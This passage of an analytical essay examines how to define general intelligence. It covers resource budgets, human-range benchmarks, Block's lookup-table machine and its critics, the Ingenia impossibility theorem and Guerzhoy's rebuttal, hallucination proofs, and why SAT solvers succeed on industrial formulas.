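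Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. This is true, but it relies on counting every problem equally. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are more than 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those sets into two classes. Nearly all of these classifications are noise that nobody has a reason to learn. Carlsen is a better example because chess is a task people care about. But losing to a computer shows only that people aren't the best at chess, and their abilities could still be broad. The two sides use different sets of tasks and different resource limits, so both can be right.

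The paper also uses the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover every computable task. It argues that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But a system does not have to spread its energy evenly, and some skills, such as reading, help with thousands of tasks. The paper calls Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence unfeasible, but the theorem does not apply directly to that measure because the measure gives simple environments more weight.

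The practical argument for specialists is stronger. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses a simple model in which a system's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability. If scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to achieve, the products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized system is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalizes weaknesses. In the comments, Wei Dai asked why evolution hadn't already filled the world with specialists if they are so much better, and noted that people had instead learned hundreds of specialties, such as chemical engineering and programming, that evolution never prepared them for. The essay's author replied that human power took a long time to accumulate and depended on earlier work. That may be so, but a species that can learn chemical engineering without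 having evolved for it is general in a sense that matters.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the ability to learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. Their definition still depends on a set of tasks. The first part covers the tasks people can do, and for the second they don't say which tasks count as useful.

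### Human range as the reference

Majumdar calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors, because they don't specify the tasks. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Hassabis made such a forecast in May 2026, saying AGI was possible within five years. But he has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That description is vague but far from empty, since it clearly excludes a machine that could hold a conversation but never learn a new job.

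*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make the human range precise. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Following a theory that psychologists developed from human test results, it divides cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Each area is measured with adapted human tests and counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory storage was among their most serious weaknesses.

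This definition largely meets Majumdar's demand because it names the areas, the weights and the tests, but the weights are still a choice. A system with full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, even though it would forget a new colleague's name every day. Doubling the weight of memory would lower its score to 82%, and counting only its weakest area would lower it to 0. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition inconsistent because human cognition isn't general, but their objection is to the word "general", not to the measurement.

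In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take a less formal approach. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that, by reasonable standards, some existing AI systems have it. According to Daily Nous, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think people can recognize clear cases without one, such as humans having general intelligence and pocket calculators lacking it. They set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence, because they consider it too remote from most discussion of AI.

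The commentary's appeal to clear cases answers the charge of meaninglessness well. Most people can use the word "healthy" without listing every disease and how much each one counts. But clear cases help less with a system that resembles neither a person nor a calculator. One reader, Daniel Story, also noticed that the commentary shifts its standard. It defines general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes some tasks that involve controlling a body, but it calls requiring a body human-centred bias. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still not meet the definition.

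The commentary also disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about how to score the same tasks. They measure intelligence entirely by speed of learning. The commentary argues that slow learning doesn't imply lower intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a year. Naming the tasks doesn't settle this disagreement, which is one reason Majumdar's definition also requires a score and a budget.

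Anyone who uses the human range also has to decide which humans to include. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay from October 2025, objects to requiring an AGI to do anything that any human can do. No single person can meet that standard. If 1% of people mastered each of 20 skills, independently of the others, a given person would have a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of mastering all 20. The essay instead proposes a bar no higher than the average person, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that match the best people at everything.

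A commenter took the opposite view, arguing that everything interesting humanity does is something most people can't do. Years of warnings about AGI had concerned machines that could do those things, so applying the term to weaker ones would mislead people. Another commenter pointed out that the average person is an awkward standard for skills most people never learn. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for instance, yet one would expect an AGI to play at least moderately well. This commenter suggested comparing the machine with a median person who has had a month's training in the task.

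The month of training is a resource budget that makes the comparison much clearer, but it suits some purposes better than others. An employer who wants to know whether a machine could take over routine office work can learn a lot by comparing it with a newly trained clerk. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could design a new weapon has to compare it with the best weapons designers, however few there are.

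## Lookup tables and whether the method of solution counts

In principle, a machine could match chess players and doctors, who solve problems by thinking, just by looking up every answer in a list. If the list is complete, the machine scores perfectly both on average and in the worst case, so neither score distinguishes it from a perfect reasoner. Philosophers disagree about whether such a machine would be intelligent, and about whether the example matters if nobody could ever build one.

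### Block's machine

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper argues against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligent", Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

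He imagined an enormous team of programmers writing down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

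The machine meets the definition, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches text, and a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they show nothing about his skill. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He accepted that intelligent minds could work in different ways, but thought none could work like his machine.

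### The size of the table

Suppose the judge's side of the conversation contains 1,000 bits, so the judge could have typed any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different things. With 95 printable characters available, that takes only about 152 characters, or two lines of text. The machine needs an entry for each possibility, or about 10³⁰¹ in total. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10²²¹ entries.

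An hour of conversation requires far more. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour has room for 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. A branching table that stores one reply to each remark avoids much of the repetition. If the judge types half the sentences, it needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages and estimates about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (His own figures, 50 turns with 10³⁶⁷ possible messages each, actually multiply out to more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.)

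Block knew that his machine was probably impossible to build. He replied that a definition states what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. This argument works against a purely behavioural definition, but not against one that also limits resources. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, borrowing from Newell and Simon, suggested to him a definition of this second kind, in which an intelligent system must reply sensibly and also avoid an exponential explosion of search.

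Block answered that if "avert" means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because their brains may only postpone it for long enough. If "avert" means postponing the explosion, a version of his table with some memory-saving tricks might qualify too. He added that Dennett concedes his main point by setting a condition that restricts what happens inside the system. But the concession is small, because a tester can measure a machine's size and time its replies without knowing how it works.

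### What a judge can learn from asking

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) writes that most philosophers think passing the Turing Test can't establish intelligence, yet refusing to credit a machine that really passed would seem like mere "orneriness". He defends the test by arguing that it can show that a machine meets the further conditions critics demand, if they accept statistical instead of logical proof and consider only machines that could physically exist.

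In complexity theory, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a questioner tests a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a woman says she can taste the difference between two teas. For each cup, a tester who can't taste the difference tosses a coin in secret to decide which tea to pour, then asks her to name it. If she is only guessing, her chance of naming 20 cups in a row correctly is about one in a million. More cups would make that chance as small as the tester likes, though never zero.

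A judge can test for a lookup table in a similar way. Aaronson cites an upper bound of roughly 10¹²² bits on any observable process. A table with that many replies would cover at most one in 10¹⁷⁹ of the conversations in which the judge types 1,000 bits. If the judge picks one of these conversations at random and the machine still replies sensibly, it almost certainly isn't using such a table.

Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) tightened the limit by including the time signals take to travel. For example, a reply due within ten seconds can't come from an entry more than five light-seconds away. His *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) concludes that a memorizing machine could pass a test of a few seconds at most.

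This argument depends on the judge being unpredictable. Many people begin with the weather or ask how the other party is, and programmers can prepare for that. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Two unforeseeable lines of text may therefore be a stronger test than an hour of small talk.

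### What a small program must contain

Ruling out a table doesn't show what the machine does instead. Hector Levesque, an AI researcher, explored this question with a simpler task, addition, in a thought experiment called the Summation Room. A man who can't add sits in a room and produces correct sums by following a book of instructions. Suppose he must be able to add any twenty numbers of up to ten digits each. A book that listed every answer would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so a book that fits in the room must contain a real method of adding.

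The book's method might still be a poor one, such as drawing a pencil stroke for every unit and then counting the strokes. That takes only a line to explain, but one sum could require almost 200 billion strokes, which would take more than 6,000 years at one a second. To ensure a good method, a tester has to limit the time as well as the size of the book.

Levesque was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Aaronson reports that many critics thought Searle's example misled people into picturing something as simple as a giant table. They said a compact, fast program would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason. This suggests that a program has a mind if its size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the conversation, while a table that grows exponentially does not.

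Aaronson finds this proposal very interesting and admits that it flatters his "complexity-theoretic pride", but he doesn't endorse it. He argues instead that people judge one another after a finite exchange, so some lookup table could pass any such test. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass must therefore argue that passing would take too many resources, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving that soon.

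Compactness is also less certain evidence of reasoning in conversation than in addition. Block thought that a computer simulating a person's brain, cell by cell, might avoid the exponential explosion and still not think, though he only sketched an argument. If he is right, limits on size and time don't guarantee thought. But under a definition based on solving problems, a simulation that solved new problems as well as the original person would be just as capable.

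### Whether the table is mindless

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, questioned the intuition that the table has no intelligence. He asked how anyone could have produced it. If actors had recorded Aunt Bertha's side of every possible conversation, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay, and McDermott rules that out as cheating. He supposes instead that an ordinary program could reproduce her thinking. An automatic procedure, similar to those that programmers use to speed up code, could then turn this program into a table:

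1. List every message the judge could type first.
2. For each message, work out in advance what the program would reply and what it would then remember.
3. Do the same for every possible second message, and continue until the hour is used up.
4. Delete the program's memory and reasoning, which no longer affect any reply.

The replies stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, so it is not the clear counterexample Block needed.

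But the lack of a clear boundary proves little, since no one can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald either. McDermott's objection to the actors also applies to his own procedure. Working out every reply in advance amounts to running the original program on every possible conversation, so the finished table records that program's thinking just as the other table records the actors'. He calls the procedure mindless, but all the reasoning takes place while it runs, and the table seems to need no thought only because that reasoning has already been done.

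McDermott is more convincing about Block's memory-saving tricks. He argues that nobody could shrink the table enough without solving hard research problems, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a change of topic. Suppose a judge gives his name as Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it. A complete table has separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could save a great deal of space by merging them, storing the name and inserting it into the reply. But the machine would then be keeping track of facts as well as looking up replies.

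### Finite conversations and actual budgets

Polynomial growth is a poor test of whether a system is intelligent, because growth rates describe what happens as conversations get longer without limit. Block points out that no human could pass a test lasting 500 years, and Aaronson doubts that extending the test to every length makes sense.

A growth rate does not determine how much time or memory a machine needs for conversations of one fixed length. A machine could use a table for the first 1,000 bits and an efficient program after that. It would meet the polynomial standard, because the table has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries however long the conversation lasts. A program whose running time grew exponentially but very slowly would fail the standard, even if it were fast in every conversation anyone ever had.

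A definition meant for real systems therefore has to state an actual budget, such as ten seconds per reply and as many stored items as the brain has synapses, about 10¹⁴. A table of that size could cover only about 46 bits of unpredictable typing, or seven characters. This greatly weakens Block's dilemma, because a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion until the test ends, and an ordinary table can't do that within the budget.

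Budgets work less well when there are few possible questions. A noughts and crosses board has nine squares, each empty or marked with one of two symbols, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements. A notebook could list a good move for each arrangement that comes up in play, so perfect play would be weak evidence of reasoning even under a tight budget.

### The cost of finding the program

The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out another possibility, which Aaronson added to his essay in August 2011. An efficient program that passes the Turing test might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate the human brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that no human could write. Some researchers have since claimed to prove that finding a human-like program is intractable.

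Finding a program that solves a problem can take far more work than running it. For a safe with a 100-digit combination, a program that enters the right digits is short and finishes at once, but someone looking for the combination by trial might need 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If a developer somehow learned the combination and put it in the program, the program's speed would not show whether it could open other safes. Chollet's measure is one attempt to allow for this, as it gives systems less credit for built-in knowledge.

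How strongly success indicates intelligence therefore depends on the resources used, including those used in preparation. Suppose a student answers all 20 questions in an exam correctly, and the examiner knows she had time to memorize at most 1,000 answers. If the questions came from a published list of 1,000, she may have relied on memory alone. But if the examiner drew them at random from a million, the chance that she had memorized all 20 answers is about one in 10⁶⁰. The examiner can then be confident that she worked out at least some of the answers, even without knowing how.

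## Whether impossibility proofs reach human-like behaviour

Gil Kalai raised the possibility that an efficient human-like program exists but takes exponential resources to find. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something similar about machine learning. They describe a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like program by training it on examples of what people do. According to their "Ingenia Theorem", no method can do this in a reasonable time. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it carefully.

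The theorem requires the program to do only slightly better than chance on average. A defender of heuristics therefore can't reply that the worst instances are rare, as they could to most hardness results, which concern the worst instance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects instead that the proof concerns data in general and not human behaviour in particular.

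### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia has a source of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. A distribution, D, determines how likely each pair is. In the theorem, a situation is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. Several behaviours may be acceptable in one situation. For example, there are many ordinary replies to "How are you?"

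Van Rooij and colleagues give their hypothetical engineer an easier job than a real engineer's. Her examples contain no errors, and she can use any existing or future learning method. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a human exists. Her own program can be up to K bits long, where K is the memory available to her.

Her program, A, passes if

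Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something acceptable in a randomly drawn situation s. Bₛ is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation and B is the set of all behaviours, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Dr. Ingenia's chance of success when she trains a program, δ(n), only has to meet the same condition, so she doesn't have to succeed every time.

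Suppose one behaviour in four is acceptable, situations are 100 bits long and d is 2. A program then passes if it is right 25.01% of the time, and a training method succeeds if one run in 10,000 produces such a program. These requirements are deliberately weak, because if no fast method can beat guessing by even 0.01 percentage points, no fast method can match people either. The task of producing such a program is called AI-by-Learning.

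### How the proof works

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each string of n bits has a label, 0 or 1, and the solver can draw random labelled strings. She knows that either some fast program of at most k bits gives the right label every time, or no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to say which is true.

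Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some program of k bits predicts the labels perfectly or none does much better than guessing. If k is 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ such programs, and labels that follow a rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know it.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some fast learner solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its two labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
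3. Run the learner many times. If one run in 10,000 succeeds, 100,000 runs will include a success more than 99.99% of the time.
4. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
5. If it beats chance by the required margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learner will almost certainly find one that beats chance. If no permitted program beats chance, the learner can't return one that does, because K limits it to those programs. So a fast learner would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem.

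This solution relies on random samples and occasionally gives a wrong answer. The proof must therefore assume that no fast randomized method solves every problem in NP (NP ⊄ BPP), which is slightly stronger than assuming that P and NP differ. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

The argument depends on the limit on program length, since a longer program might beat chance even when no k-bit program can. But a universal learner would still be unlikely if the limit were relaxed, because the labels could come from a strong cipher with a secret key. As in the LessWrong debate, the learner would have to break the cipher to predict the labels, however long a program it could write.

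### Situations without limit

Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as inputs get larger, so van Rooij and colleagues need a reason to think this growth matters for people. They point out that human abilities aren't confined to a fixed set of situations. Someone can play chess, work out why her opponent left the room angrily, and later use the episode in a novel. A chess program handles only the game, which has a fixed board and a small set of rules. The theorem allows success when the input size, n, is small, but they think any attempt to reach situations of human complexity would require an astronomical amount of time and data.

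They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, each of which also covers unboundedly many situations. Building the mind in pieces wouldn't help either, because a fast way to build every piece and put the pieces together would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The authors accept that current systems look impressive, but argue that engineers can't have solved the problem, because they produced these systems either with a fast method or by stopping a slow one early. The authors attribute the apparent success to weak tests, and predict that rigorous ones will keep exposing large differences between these systems and people.

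The word "astronomical" is stronger than NP-hardness can justify, because some exponential methods are far faster than others. At n = 1,000, a method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs only about 21,000. The theorem doesn't determine how quickly the number of steps grows, or how large n is for an ordinary human situation. The paper's claim that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations could hold even if those situations were a tiny share of the total. A system that errs on 2⁵⁰ of 2¹⁰⁰ situations is wrong about once in a thousand trillion. If the theorem did cover human behaviour, however, the consequence would be much worse than such rare errors, because no fast method could be relied on to do noticeably better than guessing.

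### One distribution or all of them

The informal description of Dr. Ingenia's task takes D to be the distribution of human behaviour, but Guerzhoy points out that in the proof D can be any distribution that an efficient process can sample. The paper's appendix requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof depends on this requirement because its second step gives the learner examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A learner that does well on human behaviour could fail on those examples and so not solve the NP-hard problem.

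If the learner has to cope with every such distribution, the theorem is correct, but "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, which becomes learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some of these functions are unlearnable.

Guerzhoy challenges the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels for what they show. The proof assumes nothing about human behaviour except that an efficient process can sample it, so "ImageNet labels" could replace "human behaviour" throughout. The same reasoning would then show that no program can learn to label the photographs in a reasonable time, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by an intractable task, the proof is flawed, or the network solved an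 intractable problem.

Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas human vision has to deal with scenes of any complexity. The task is to learn whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the middle of the scale. It stays easy however large the images become, yet the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every clause has only two alternatives, a fast method can solve it. To show that the formula is hard, someone would have to examine its structure, and the same is true of human behaviour.

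The dispute depends on the order of "every" and "some". The theorem averages over situations, so it allows a program to fail in many of them. But it takes the worst case over distributions, and each distribution determines both which situations come up and which behaviours are right. The table separates three claims that are easily confused.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For every fast learner, there is some distribution it fails to learn. | Follows from the theorem, if NP ⊄ BPP |
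| Every fast learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour. | Needed for the conclusion about decoys, but not proved |
| Some fast learner that people can build succeeds on the distribution of human behaviour. | Needed for AGI through machine learning, but not proved |

Each learner fails on some problem, but this doesn't show that they all fail on human behaviour. The problem may differ from learner to learner, just as every tennis player can lose to someone without any one opponent beating everyone.

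Taken literally, the claim that every fast learner fails on human behaviour is probably false. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human behaviour exists and that it may run quickly, as the tractable cognition thesis implies. If it does, a "learner" that ignored its examples and printed that program would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write this learner, so it doesn't help engineers, but it shows that a single distribution can't be intractable in the theorem's sense. Finding the program might still be intractable, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard that is for human behaviour.

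Children are a less artificial example. If thinking is computation, as the authors assume, then a child's development is a computational process that arrives at human-like behaviour after some years of experience. Children have advantages over Dr. Ingenia, because they start with a brain that evolution shaped and can ask questions and try things out instead of only collecting examples. Still, they show that some physical processes can learn to behave like a human. It remains open whether engineers can build a learner that does the same.

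The theorem does count against one common argument for AGI, that human behaviour is computable and so enough data and computing power are bound to reproduce it. If all Dr. Ingenia knows about D is that an efficient process generates it, no fast method is guaranteed to work. This supports the authors' objection to people who call AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. He argues only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be intractable to learn, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is tractable.

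### The low bar and actual behaviour

The authors call their result a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI, because they gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. Guerzhoy replies that they simplified her task in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring a method that works for any distribution. A real engineer only has to deal with the data that people produce.

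This difference is easy to see because the pass mark is low. Suppose behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters. There are more than 10¹⁹⁷ possible strings of that length, and almost all of them are gibberish, so random guessing practically never produces a sensible reply. Suppose instead that a program always types "I'm not sure" and fills the rest with spaces. If a person might say that in one situation in 100, the program succeeds 1% of the time, which is far better than guessing. As long as that share doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer, the program solves AI-by-Learning for typed conversation.

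A program with one line of text can meet the lowest standard for typed conversation, though nobody would call it human-like. The argument that higher standards must be out of reach because even the lowest one is therefore fails for typed conversation. The paper's claim that existing AI systems don't meet the lowest standard can't be right for this kind of behaviour either. A system that meets it may still be very unlike a person, but showing that requires evidence from tests and can't be deduced from the theorem.

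One of the authors' arguments against treating AI systems as models of the mind doesn't depend on the theorem. A program that matched human behaviour perfectly might still work differently from a human mind, as Block's machine would. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful, but it concerns how a system works rather than how well it performs.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to a proof about human behaviour itself. He doesn't claim that nobody could ever overcome them.

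A proof about human behaviour would need an exact description of how that behaviour is distributed, and nobody has one. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's comments online suggest that the proof's restriction to distributions an efficient process can sample is important. He answers that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows examples in which people constantly type strings that no person would type. Actual behaviour has a great deal of structure. For instance, photographs contain regular patterns, and chess players make legal moves.

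Someone might instead look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, so a record of what they do could include the output of functions that nobody can work out from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the steps and the examples include them, learning becomes easier. If the examples leave out the steps, the task may be impossible but also uninteresting. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, if the key stays secret. The complex algorithms that people do carry out probably already exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its training data.

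Finding a hard part wouldn't be enough anyway, because the pass mark is so low. Suppose 99% of situations are so hard that a program can only guess, with a 25% chance of success, and the remaining 1% are easy. The program's average is 25.75%, well above the 25.01% in the earlier example. A proof that human behaviour is intractable by the authors' definition would have to show that almost all of it is hard.

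The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias helps on every problem, but the right one can help enormously on a particular problem. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small filters to every part of an image, so learning to recognise an edge or an eye in one corner helps them recognise it in another. This bias suits photographs well. An impossibility proof for human-like behaviour would have to rule out every bias that might suit that behaviour equally well. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find such a bias, although they may never find one.

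In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from the existence of people. If physical processes can't efficiently produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such luck. The argument works against anyone who claims that producing such creatures is intractable by any means, including the LessWrong contributor who accepted that evolution had been extraordinarily lucky. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning to match a given pattern of behaviour, which evolution never had to do.

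### Errors that are certain but may be rare

A dispute about language models depends on a similar question. In 2024, Ziwei Xu and two colleagues proved that every such model must hallucinate. Hallucinating usually means stating something false as if it were true, but they counted any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

The proof uses a method called diagonalization. In simplified form, it lists all possible models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and all possible questions in the same way. It then defines a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from M₁'s answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from those of both M₁ and M₂, and so on down the list. In this world, M₅ is wrong about every question from the fifth onwards. Every other model also fails on infinitely many questions, and no amount of training can prevent this.

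Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025 that hallucinations can become so rare that they hardly matter, given enough good training data. Both results can hold in the same invented world. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is right about only the first ten questions then makes a mistake about once in 1,000 questions. A model that is right about only the first 20 makes one about once in a million. No model is perfect, but for any error rate above zero, some model matches or beats it.

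The reply shows that infinitely many errors need not be a practical problem, but engineers may still be unable to make errors rare with the resources they have. Suppose people ask about a million unrelated facts equally often, and each training example reveals one of them at random. Covering 99% of the facts would take about 4.6 million examples. With a thousand trillion facts, it would take about 4.6 thousand trillion, which is more than anyone could collect.

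Pointing out that hard questions are rare is a good answer to Xu and his colleagues, because they prove only that errors exist. It doesn't answer the Ingenia theorem, which already averages over situations. A critic of that theorem has to argue that human behaviour isn't one of the hard distributions, or at least that nobody has shown it to be one. In both proofs, though, an imaginary opponent examines the system before deciding which answers count as correct. Ordinary facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, don't depend on what a model has learned.

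## Why problems that are hard in theory are often solved in practice

Nobody designs ordinary tasks to make computers fail. An engineer checking a chip or a company planning its deliveries only needs to solve particular instances, and programs now solve many large instances of NP-hard problems. Whether this means that real-world problems are easier than the worst case depends on why the programs succeed, which researchers understand much better for some problems than for others.

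### How solvers handle satisfiability

Satisfiability (SAT) was the first problem proved NP-complete, and checking all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables quickly becomes infeasible as n grows. Yet programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from checking hardware, analysing software and planning, according to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026).

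Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver gives one variable a trial value and works out what follows. For example, if x is false, the clause "x or y" forces y to be true. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it traces the trial values responsible and adds a new clause that forbids that combination. If making x false and z true always leads to a contradiction, the new clause is "x or not z", which rules out a quarter of all assignments regardless of how many variables the formula has.

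The same solvers can struggle with random formulas that have fewer than a thousand variables. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. When there are few clauses per variable, almost every formula has many solutions and the solver soon finds one. When there are many, almost no formula has a solution, and contradictions appear early. The change happens near 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest around that point, where solutions are rare or absent but the solver often has to set many variables before an earlier wrong choice leads to a contradiction.

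The average number of solutions is a poor guide to whether a typical random formula has any, so using it to predict where formulas stop having solutions gives the wrong answer. Each clause is false under one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average doesn't fall below 1 until there are about 5.19 clauses per variable. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the average is about 10⁴⁰, although almost every such formula has no solutions. The average is this high because a tiny share of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

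The threshold is also of little use for predicting how hard industrial formulas are. Singh and colleagues report that the difficulty of these formulas is largely unrelated to their ratio of clauses to variables. Researchers have therefore looked for structure that industrial formulas have and random ones lack.

### Rival explanations of the solvers' success

One possible explanation is the backdoor, a set of variables that, once given the right values, lets a solver reach a solution through simple forced steps. If a formula with a million variables had a backdoor of 20, a solver that knew which 20 they were would have to try at most about a million combinations. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work that found backdoors of around 1% of the variables in many industrial formulas, compared with about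 50% in random ones. But 1% of a million variables is still 10,000, and no solver could try 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

Modular structure is another possible explanation. Many industrial formulas divide into clusters of variables that share many clauses with one another and few with other clusters, so a solver might be able to handle one cluster at a time. However, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT remains NP-hard even for formulas that divide well into such clusters. For example, 100 copies of a hard formula, each with its own variables, form a formula that divides perfectly into 100 clusters but is no easier to solve than the original.

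The last candidate, treewidth, measures how far the network of links between variables is from being a tree. If the treewidth is low, an algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece, in time that grows exponentially only with the treewidth (a case of fixed-parameter tractability). But many industrial formulas have a large treewidth and are still easy for solvers.

Zulkoski and colleagues tested all these explanations on about 7,000 formulas. The table gives the share of the variation in log solving time that their statistical models accounted for. The mixed industrial formulas came from several years of solver competitions, and the others came from one program-testing tool.

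| Information in the model | Mixed industrial formulas | Formulas from one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 3% | 84% |
| Size and treewidth | 5% | 91% |
| Size and modular structure | 6% | 86% |
| Size and backdoors | 14% | 87% |
| Best combination tested | 29% | 93% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers could estimate backdoors for only 420 of the roughly 1,200 mixed formulas. Still, even the best combination explained only 29% of the variation among those formulas. The models did much better on formulas from one tool, but formula size alone accounted for most of the variation there.

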